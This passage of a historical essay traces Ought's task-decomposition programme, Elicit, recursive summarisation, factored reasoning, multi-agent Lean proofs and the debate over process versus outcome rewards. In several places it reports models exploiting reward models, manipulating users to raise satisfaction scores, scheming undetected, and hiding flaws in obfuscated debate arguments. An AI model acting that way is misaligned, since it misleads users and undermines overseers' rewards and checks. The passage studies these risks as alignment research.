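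In August, during Ought's *AMA*, an "ask me anything" session there, someone asked what a small model inside Elicit would do. Ought gave the example of checking whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who received which treatment. Elicit could split this into separate questions about the participants and the researchers, then narrow it to whether there was a placebo, and finally to whether a particular paragraph mentioned one. A model can answer the last question easily, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

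The same person worried that the small models might themselves be misaligned. Ought replied that smaller models were less likely to scheme undetected, and that narrow tasks made it easier to collect good feedback and search for failures. Only the second argument still applies when a large model does the work. A year later, George and Stuhlmüller used GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available, to check single sentences. A company has little reason to use a small model for a small task when the best model is also the easiest to rent.

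Ought also described the risks of combining research with a product. An impressive experiment might be of no use to customers, and the best solution to a customer's problem might just be a larger model. Models were only just good enough to replace the crowd workers in its experiments, which limited what the lab could learn from them. A team committed to splitting up tasks might also do so when it didn't help. Ought thought it was managing these tensions, but wrote that it would probably "have a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit".

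By then more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month. Users reported saving one or two hours a week. These figures show that people found it useful, but they don't measure how often its answers were right. Ought said it would probably run a more formal evaluation at some point, perhaps a randomised trial.

### A company with the same mission

Thirteen months later, Elicit became a for-profit company. Ought (2023) announced on 25 September that it had sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Most of the staff moved to the new company. Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt approved the sale as Ought's board. According to the announcement, none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, and an independent valuer and non-profit lawyers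 had advised them.

Ought received a stake in Elicit, though the announcement gives neither its size nor the sale price. The non-profit expected to do very little for several years, and said it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors. At the time, Elicit had raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 monthly users. By April 2024, according to Latent Space, it had passed $1 million in annual revenue four months after launching its paid product.

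Elicit argued that its business and its safety work supported each other. *Discovering Alignment Windfalls Reduces AI Risk*, which it published in February 2024, contrasts alignment taxes with alignment windfalls. An alignment tax is the money, time or performance that a company gives up to make its AI safer. An alignment windfall is a safety measure that also increases profits within about a year. Elicit thought researchers would pay for a system whose steps they could inspect, because they stake their reputations on what they publish. It also thought other companies would then copy the approach out of self-interest.

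This works as long as customers can tell when an answer is wrong. George and Stuhlmüller had found that many errors in summaries were too subtle for non-experts to notice. If customers can't see such errors, they reward a product for looking reliable, which is the problem Ought set out to solve. Showing the source next to each claim helps, because customers can check a few claims. But the benefit also disappears if a competitor's single large model becomes more accurate than a system of supervised steps, and Elicit would then have to choose between its method and its sales.

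### How much supervision remains

On an undated page about safety, Elicit still describes its product as "built using process supervision". The company says it prefers transparent systems made of limited components to large, opaque models, and is building the infrastructure to coordinate "millions of AI workers". It gives no error rate there and doesn't explain how the individual steps are supervised. Ought's public tools have also received less attention, and the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms lists no change to ICE after April 2025.

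Dividing a review into searching, screening, extracting and summarising gives users and developers places to look for mistakes. Stuhlmüller's test of research agents on 100 cancer-drug papers suggested that this is an advantage over a system that returns only a finished report. But users who inspect the steps of a review aren't training the models that carry them out. When Elicit builds a step on another company's model, as it did with GPT-3 and GPT-4, it controls the instructions and can check the output, but the other company decides what to reward in training. Ought had partly accepted this limit in 2022, when it said it couldn't fully avoid end-to-end training and hoped only to reduce it.

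Elicit's interests have since moved back towards Ought's original questions. In posts in April and May 2026, it discussed tasks whose results are hard to verify, and asked why models that were getting better at long tasks still gave little help with planning a drug's clinical development. Elicit had improved its answers about trials by comparing them with answers that people had written, such as descriptions of a placebo. That method can't be used in the same way for a development plan, because the plan may take ten years to succeed or fail and nobody can write the correct answer beforehand.

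## 2021 to 2026: splitting tasks among language models outside Ought

In September 2021, while Ought was turning Elicit into a tool for reading papers, a team at OpenAI taught GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by dividing them up. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) studied how people could train a model on a task when its output takes too long to check. They cited Ought on the open question of how far natural tasks can be divided, and Paul Christiano was one of the team's two managers.

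### A tree of summaries

Their version of GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words, so a fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. The first group usually contained 10 to 13 passages. If every group had 12 members, three rounds of combining would cover 12³, or 1,728, passages. The model was also given as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to help it make sense of passages from the middle of a book.

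People trained the model one node of the tree at a time. A labeller either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two that it had written. The labeller needed to read only the text for that node. Without the tree, they would have had to read the whole book, which Wu and colleagues estimated would cost more than 50 times as much per example. The score for a summary trained the model only on that node, not on the nodes that had supplied its input. This is close to what Ought later called process-based training, since the reward for each step depended on how well the model did that step.

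The summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of the books. Most mentioned important events, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best summary from the fully trained model starts with his election in 2008, while the best human summary starts with his years as a schoolboy in Hawaii. A summary from a version of the model trained only to imitate people mentions a woman called Laura, who has advanced breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

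When a book is summarised through a tree of tasks, whoever summarises one passage can't tell which details will matter later, just as the helpers in Ought's SAT sessions couldn't. If they leave out a letter that decides the ending, nobody further up the tree can notice, because they read only summaries. A judge at the top may then prefer a summary that represents its inputs faithfully but misses the point of the book. Rewards passed down from the finished summary could have taught the model to keep such letters, but then each node would no longer have been supervised separately.

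### Brackets inside brackets

The book project used a fixed split, so the model never had to work out how to divide the task. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, tried GPT-3 both on problems with a fixed split and on problems where the model had to find one. The group wanted preliminary evidence on whether factored cognition, a term it took from Ought, could work with real models.

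One task was arithmetic with nested brackets. To evaluate (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, the model could first write (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, then −5 × 6, and finally −30. In the other task, each function was defined by using a simpler one several times. GPT-3 received some requests to list the smaller values it needed and separate requests to combine them.

| Depth | Brackets, with steps | Brackets, answer only | Functions, divided | Functions, answer only |
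|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Padding the prompt with blank tokens, which gave the model as much computation without any steps, didn't help. But GPT-3 wrote all the steps of a bracket problem in one response, so that task tests the value of writing steps down more than the value of dividing them among helpers. The functions are a better test of dividing work, and accuracy on them collapsed much faster. The instructions may be part of the reason. One example prompt that EleutherAI published lists f(3) and f(7) as the values needed for g(5), although by the prompt's own definition g(5) requires f(6) and f(2).

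GPT-3 scored at most 22.5% on MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, where guessing gives 20%. Some problems require recognizing that distance equals speed times time, a step the worked examples often left implicit. Dividing the work therefore helped when the examples showed how to divide it, but not when the model had to find the idea needed to divide the problem.

### Subquestions without the question

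Two years later, researchers at Anthropic divided questions for a different purpose: to learn whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model really reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members.

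They compared three ways of reasoning. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons freely before it answers. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them in a single response. In the third, called factored decomposition, the model lists subquestions, and a fresh copy of the model answers each one, given only that subquestion. For example, a copy might be asked only how many members the band Guster had. The original model then fills these answers into its remaining subquestions and continues until it is ready to answer the main question.

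The researchers measured faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. If the final answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on what it had written. They also biased the prompt, for instance by having the user suggest an answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
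| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The last two columns differ mainly in whether the contexts are separate, so comparing them shows the effect of isolation. Writing subquestions, even in a shared context, accounted for most of the sensitivity to inserted mistakes. Only isolation protected against bias. With subquestions in a shared context, the model was more easily swayed than with an ordinary chain of thought. Isolation helps because a helper who is asked how many members Guster had never sees the biasing hint.

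This protection lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. The model scored 79.7% when it saw example answers and replied without reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only a third of the gain from a chain of thought. On elementary science questions, factored decomposition did worse than no reasoning, scoring 85.7% against 88.0%. These are the clearest measurements of the trade-off that Ought's programme depends on, in which hiding context makes the reasoning easier to trust but the answers somewhat worse.

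The faithfulness tests have limits too. If an answer changes when the reasoning changes, it must depend on that reasoning, but it may also depend on something the model didn't write down. The copy of the model that gives the final answer still sees the original question, including the hint, and can ignore the subanswers. The model split the questions itself, but only after seeing 14 that the researchers had split, revising examples whose subquestions made no sense in isolation.

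### A million moves

By 2025, most people who divided work among models wanted the models to do more, and oversight had become a secondary concern. The most extreme case was *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), from the company Cognizant. The paper uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models of the time could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues chose 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

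They gave each move to a separate call of a model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The system kept asking for the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right one with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When p is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes solves the whole puzzle without a mistake about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises this to about 99% and takes only about four answers per move. To reduce mistakes that several calls share, the system also discarded answers in the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong has often got the move wrong too.

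The system solved the puzzle without error, and small models without special reasoning training were enough. Isolating the helpers from earlier moves improved their work, because a long record of those moves tends to distract a model. But a helper can learn everything relevant about earlier moves from the position of the disks, and design and policy questions rarely allow this. Helpers that choose correctly also give identical moves, so their votes are easy to count. For other tasks, Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge which answers mean the same thing.

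They divided the task into steps themselves and left open how a system might find a good division. They also acknowledge that anyone could write a short program to solve the puzzle. The result shows that unreliable, isolated helpers can carry out a known procedure without error, but like Elkins's two lambda terms, it isn't evidence that isolated helpers could discover one.

### Pointers again

A month later, *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), from MIT, let the model choose how to split the task. The method stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model only the input's length and opening. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, cut it up, send the pieces to further model calls and store the answers in other variables. These variables closely resemble the pointers in Ought's workspaces, which let a person pass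 on a text without having read it. The paper cites the OpenAI book project as an earlier method for one specific task, so it has at least an indirect link to Ought's work.

They tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls, on four tasks. The model had to answer questions about a body of code, find facts scattered over 1,000 documents, label and count nearly all the entries in a long list, and compare nearly every pair of entries in a list.

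| | Code | Documents | Counting | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Input in a variable, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, nearly all of the gain came from keeping the input out of the prompt, before the model delegated anything. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored slightly higher, at 94.0. Letting another model, Qwen3-Coder, make further calls lowered its score on the code questions from 66.0 to 56.0. Delegation mattered when the answer depended on almost every line of the input.

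The pairs task is the best evidence here for dividing the work. GPT-5 failed completely when it read the task's lists directly, and lack of space can't explain the failure, because the lists were about 32,000 tokens long and the model's limit was 272,000. But the test had only 20 questions, and comparing pairs of entries is about as easy to divide as any task could be.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a larger model working in this way. They focused on the top-level call, which splits the task, because answering a subquestion is much like answering any other question. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28%, even though the training examples came from unrelated subjects. Splitting tasks seems to be a skill that a model can learn and apply to new subjects, as Ought had hoped when it trained GPT-2.

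*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) builds the same ability into the text a model writes. When the model writes a call marker, its current context pauses and a new one opens with only the subquestion. A second marker closes the new context and passes back only the answer. This is almost exactly the structure of HCH, with a model in place of Hugh. A follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), examines how such models handle problems unlike those in their training.

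### When more helpers make things worse

Wentworth compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, and developers of agents (models that use tools and work through a task on their own) have since run into some bureaucratic problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, keeping tools, instructions and computation the same. More capable models performed better in every arrangement. Teams helped only when their way of coordinating suited the structure of the task, and lowered performance when it did not.

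*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), named after a book about why adding programmers can delay a project, measures how token use changes with the size of a team of agents building web applications. Tokens per agent fell until a team had about eight members, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, because total tokens kept rising as teams grew, and tokens per agent don't measure the application's quality or how soon it was ready.

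Companies that sell these systems give similar warnings. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* says that developers often use several agents where one would do better, and describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems before finding that they needed better instructions for a single agent instead. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result, but struggle when they have to work as long-lived colleagues without a hierarchy. That favours Ought's tree of questions over the looser, more conversational groups that Wentworth found more promising, at least for the models of 2026.

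Some large jobs do divide well. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. People can test whether Linux builds without judging the agents' reasoning. Mathematical proof allows a stricter check because a computer can examine every step.

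### Thirty thousand cards

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995. The agents rewrote a simplified version of his argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Anthropic reported that this took 11 days, about six billion tokens of output and 13 million lines of code.

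The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each statement has its own card, and an agent can either prove the statement directly or show that it follows from other statements, which get their own cards.

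In outline, a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a certain curve. One part of the proof links that curve to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. Another part turns this form into one that can't exist. Lean can check that the theorem follows from these parts before anyone has proved them, and different agents can then work on the parts at the same time.

Lean checked the proof of each of the 29,511 theorems behind the final result, so an agent could rely on another agent's card without trusting whoever had proved it or asking several agents to vote. Checking the whole proof takes just under six hours on a computer with 96 processor cores. The same check defeats the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano had found in debates, where one fatal flaw is hidden among too many steps to examine, but nobody has a checker of this kind for an argument about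 eye surgery.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that judgement was still necessary, because Lean can reject a bad proof but can't identify a false statement before an agent wastes effort trying to prove it. So other agents usually reviewed a statement before work on it began. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Prove2Me also checked each card separately, so after the last one closed, the team recompiled all of them and made sure that no chain of proofs was circular.

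People wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, who led the work, occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon. Wiles and the mathematicians who simplified his argument had already divided the proof into its main parts, and the agents split those into thousands of smaller ones. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. As evidence on Ought's first bet, the result shows that models can divide an argument people have already found and understood into pieces small enough to check.

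Unlike Ought's isolated helpers, the agents knew the mathematical literature, shared a plan and read one another's work. On the tenth day, one agent took over a step that another had expected to take weeks. It finished in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written a few days earlier already contained the hard part in another form. A helper who had seen only that step couldn't have known about the earlier proof.

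When agents did work in isolation, they produced duplicates. In a later assessment Anthropic published, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files were word-for-word copies of statements in other files. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Lean accepted every copy because duplication, though wasteful, is not an error.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. The agents had only general tools and a shared database in which they claimed tasks and left notes, with no Prove2Me and no researcher to steer them. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third of the tokens, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

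The larger team looks better in this comparison partly because it had a newer model and a better start. Anthropic gave it 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions they required and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The lead agent still had to split the work between those milestones, so the run is good evidence that a model can organise a very large group once somebody has set the intermediate goals. The safety measures, which didn't depend on how the work was divided, were a classifier that checked every command and file edit before it ran and a separate monitor that reviewed the agents' actions.

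### Errors in the enormous theorem

The company Axiom Math worked on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

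People provided more of the structure here than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 human contributors and publish the initial plan they gave the agents, with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books. The system divided the milestones into about 380 small tasks, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

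FormaTheoria, another project on the same classification, had agents work on independent tasks in parallel but change shared results one at a time. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that this made them 4.2 times as fast as working entirely in sequence. When a source was doubtful, the system stopped and asked a person. One of the project's theorems rests on a network of 30,298 statements with 186,187 links between them, about six per statement, and the longest chain runs through 458 levels. If each level has to wait for the one below, even an unlimited number of agents would need 458 rounds. They can avoid some of the waiting by assuming a statement before anyone has proved it, as agents did on Prove2Me, but only if somebody has already worked out the right statement.

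Axiom's agents had to make every step explicit, which exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The worst was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which relied on a false claim. Specialists had built on the classification for decades without finding this mistake. Axiom's team worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

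## 2022 to 2026: training on steps and training on results

The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but no program can do the same for reasoning in ordinary English. To reward a language model for correct steps in such reasoning, a developer has to ask people which steps are right or train another model, called a process reward model, to predict their judgments. An outcome reward model also scores solutions, but it learns only from whether their final answers were right.

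*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of training on steps and training on results. Stuhlmüller and Byun had credited Uesato, of DeepMind, among others in their post.

### Twelve face masks

The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a public set of school word problems with whole-number answers. In one problem, a man called Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? One model gave the right answer, 12, but its reasoning went wrong after the first step. The table shows how each reward model's training data would label the solution.

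| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| He changes masks 3 × 2 = 6 times a day | Correct | Correct |
| Each day has two days in it, and he "goes out 6 face masks every day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

For the outcome reward model, every step gets the same label as the final answer. For the process reward model, a person marks the first major mistake, and that step and everything after it count as incorrect. A mistake is major if the step contains a false statement, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing the step. If the model had written a sensible second step but calculated 6 × 2 as 14, the outcome labels would all be "incorrect", even for the correct first step.

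After training on many such labels, either model can give a probability after each step of a new solution. An outcome reward model estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model estimates the chance that it contains no mistake so far.

These scores can be used to choose among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues had a model write 96 solutions to each problem, added up the scores of the solutions that gave the same answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. In an invented example, three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, while five give 14 and score 0.2 each. A majority vote would choose 14, but this method chooses 12, by 1.5 to 1.0, and returns the solution that scored 0.9.

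The team also used the reward models to train the language model. With an outcome reward model, the team kept the best of 96 complete solutions. When using a process reward model, it generated 96 versions of the next step, kept the best one and continued from there. The language model then learned to imitate the selected solutions.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The team measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake.

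| What the model learned from | How it picked a solution | Wrong answers | Bad reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
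| Its own solutions, chosen by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then its own, chosen by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then its own steps, chosen by a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on final answers got nearly as many problems right as models trained on human solutions. Apart from five worked examples in the prompt, they needed only a final answer of one to four tokens for each problem, while a human solution takes hundreds. But their reasoning was bad far more often. If a teacher wants to show a pupil how to solve a problem, a program can filter out solutions with wrong answers, but someone has to read the rest to find the bad explanations.

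Adding an outcome reward model closed much of this gap. On these problems, the reward model learned a good deal about individual steps from labels for final answers. Its scores matched people's labels for steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer.

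The experiment doesn't show that labels for steps taught the model more than labels for results. The process reward model was trained on only 9,856 step labels, from 1,560 solutions, and started from the outcome reward model's parameters. People checked the reasoning in 200 right answers per model, so the difference between error rates of 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions. The raters also disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both raters saw gives rates of 0.6% and 0.5%, and counting the mistakes that either rater saw gives 8.3% and 6.5%.

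Uesato and colleagues expected feedback on steps and feedback on results to differ more outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages bad reasoning. If the reward depends on how satisfied users say they are, a model may score higher by manipulating them.

### Eight hundred thousand labels

In May 2023, OpenAI reported a much clearer advantage for step labels. Its researchers, among them Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. This was about 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had used. They mostly showed the raters solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly despite a wrong answer, because these best revealed the model's weaknesses.

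For each test problem, a model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and each reward model chose the one it ranked highest. The process reward model's choice was correct on 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the outcome reward model. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. A larger pool contains more right solutions, but also more wrong ones that the reward model ranks highly, so its errors matter more.

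The two reward models had trained on different solutions, which makes the comparison less direct. The researchers therefore repeated it on a smaller scale with matched data, using their best process reward model in place of human raters. The model trained on step labels still did better.

OpenAI described the result as a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because the method it considered safer also performed better. It argued that rewarding steps trains a model to reason in a way people endorse. But in the main test, the reward model only chose among finished solutions. The test therefore measured how well the reward model identified correct answers, and didn't show how training on its scores would affect a model's reasoning.

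### The same name for a different aim

Ought had used the term differently. To Reppert and colleagues, "process" meant the explicit reasoning that leads a model to an answer, and "supervision" meant checking what individual steps produce or do. Ought's case for safety depended on not optimising any part for the final result. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a course session held in Paris in March 2023, still describes process supervision this way, as an alternative to end-to-end optimisation.

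OpenAI also had people judge the steps, but it presented its method as better "even when judged by outcomes". Most later work uses step scores to get more right answers, often without any person looking at the steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how the Math-Shepherd method replaces human raters with a program that stops a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75.

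Such a score measures whether a step helps, not whether it is correct. Suppose the program stops Tyrion's solution after the nonsense about two days in a day. The text already says that he uses 12 masks every two days, so nearly every attempt to finish it will end with 12, and the step will score close to 1. DeepMind's human raters marked that solution's reasoning as incorrect.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* also trained a step-judging model on outcomes, using only 3,200 solutions. The model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first mistake in a solution and recognize solutions that have none. It has only four billion parameters but beat GPT-5.4 Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus, though not OpenAI's older o1-mini. This fits DeepMind's finding that a model can learn to judge steps from labels on answers, at least where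 bad steps usually lead to bad answers.

### Rewards without a rater

By 2025, developers had a simpler way to train reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for its own in *DeepSeek-R1*. One of the resulting models, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards alone, with no human solutions to imitate.

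R1-Zero writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A fixed rule compares the answer with the known one, or a computer runs tests if the answer is a program, and the model is rewarded for being correct. It gets a second reward for marking where its reasoning begins and ends, but neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek suspected that human examples would keep the model from discovering better ways to think.

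For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and training compares them with one another. If r is an answer's reward, the training signal is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If four answers are right and earn 1 while twelve are wrong and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. All the text in a right answer becomes more probable, including any bad steps.

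During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches without anyone teaching it to. DeepSeek had tried the same training on smaller models, which didn't improve. That may be one reason the method hadn't caught on sooner.

DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them:

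- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Models may label steps badly, and people can't label enough of them.
- A model in training learns to exploit a reward model, and retraining the reward model costs computation and complicates the process.

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. If each answer had 20 steps (a guess), people would have had to judge more than 100 million steps to label every one, over 100 times as many as in OpenAI's dataset. In practice a model would have to do the judging, and the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

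DeepSeek also avoided outcome reward models for reasoning tasks because, like process reward models, they are trained models that another model can learn to fool. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to fool. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking several answers or guiding a search, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It added that its failures didn't prove the approach could never work.

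Fixed rules also cover only a narrow range of tasks, so DeepSeek used trained reward models for writing and open-ended questions. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds of R1's final stage, because it found that longer training with these reward models could lead the model to exploit them. Outcome rewards had prevailed, as Ought feared in 2022 they might, but mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check. Policy advice and long-range forecasts remained as hard to reward as before.

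The method also influenced models that never trained on such rewards. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from R1 to train smaller models to imitate its reasoning. One with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with rewards for correct answers reached 47.0%. This resembles training on human solutions because the student learns every step, but people didn't write or approve those steps, and the model that wrote them had learned mostly from outcomes.

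### When a total is enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that training on outcomes can require surprisingly little extra data compared with training on steps, even though a single score for a 50-step solution doesn't show which step was wrong. The proof assumes that each step has a true reward and that outcome feedback gives only the total.

Suppose a model chooses A or B in the first step of a task and C or D in the second. The values of C and D don't depend on the first choice. The four totals are 0.9 for A and C, 0.6 for A and D, 0.6 for B and C, and 0.3 for B and D. Comparing them shows that A is worth 0.3 more than B, and C 0.3 more than D. Nobody can tell from the totals whether A alone is worth 0.5 or 0.6, but the model doesn't need to know this to choose the best plan.

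In the general case, a program searches for step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible. Jia and colleagues showed that, with high probability, using these estimates changes the predicted value of any new strategy by no more than roughly

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of examples, |R| the number of possible reward functions under consideration, and δ the accepted chance of failure. C is the largest factor by which the new strategy takes some action in some situation more often than the old data did. Errors in the step estimates could have cancelled out in the totals and reappeared under a new strategy. But if many different solutions pass through the same situation, they combine its beginnings and endings in different ways, which exposes most such errors.

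The result is weaker when C is large, and C can be very large for language models. If the old data comes from ten random choices between left and right, a strategy that always goes left makes each choice only twice as often as the data does. C is then 2, provided the situation at each choice doesn't depend on earlier ones. For a language model, the situation is usually the whole text so far, and a text with ten lefts appears in only one of 1,024 random examples. This makes C 1,024, and it doubles with every further choice. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that work token by token, so their result gives little assurance about the models that made outcome training popular.

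The result also concerns previously collected data. When a model has to find good actions by trying them, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves there can be an exponential gap between learning from outcomes and learning from each step. In practice, a strong starting model reduces the difficulty. R1-Zero could already solve about one in six AIME problems when its training began, so it had some right answers to learn from.

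Jia and colleagues also examined scores of the Math-Shepherd type, in which each step earns the result expected after it. Suppose one first step leads to 0.8 points whatever the model does next. Another leads to 1 point if the model then makes the right move and nothing otherwise, and the model currently makes that move only 30% of the time. The total is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for the safe path but only 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 for the better one, so training would favour the worse path.

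The remedy is to reward each step for how much it changes the expected result. If the model currently takes each first step half the time, the expected result at the start is 0.55 points. The safe path then earns 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, and the better path earns −0.25 + 0.7 = 0.45. Jia and colleagues proved that such rewards always favour the strategy that is best by the original measure.

None of this improves the original measure. In their set-up, step rewards and outcome rewards contain the same true values and differ only in how finely they divide them. Ought worried about cases in which the final score is wrong, and a method that needs less data to learn the score would also pick up its flaws sooner.

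### Where step scores stand in 2026

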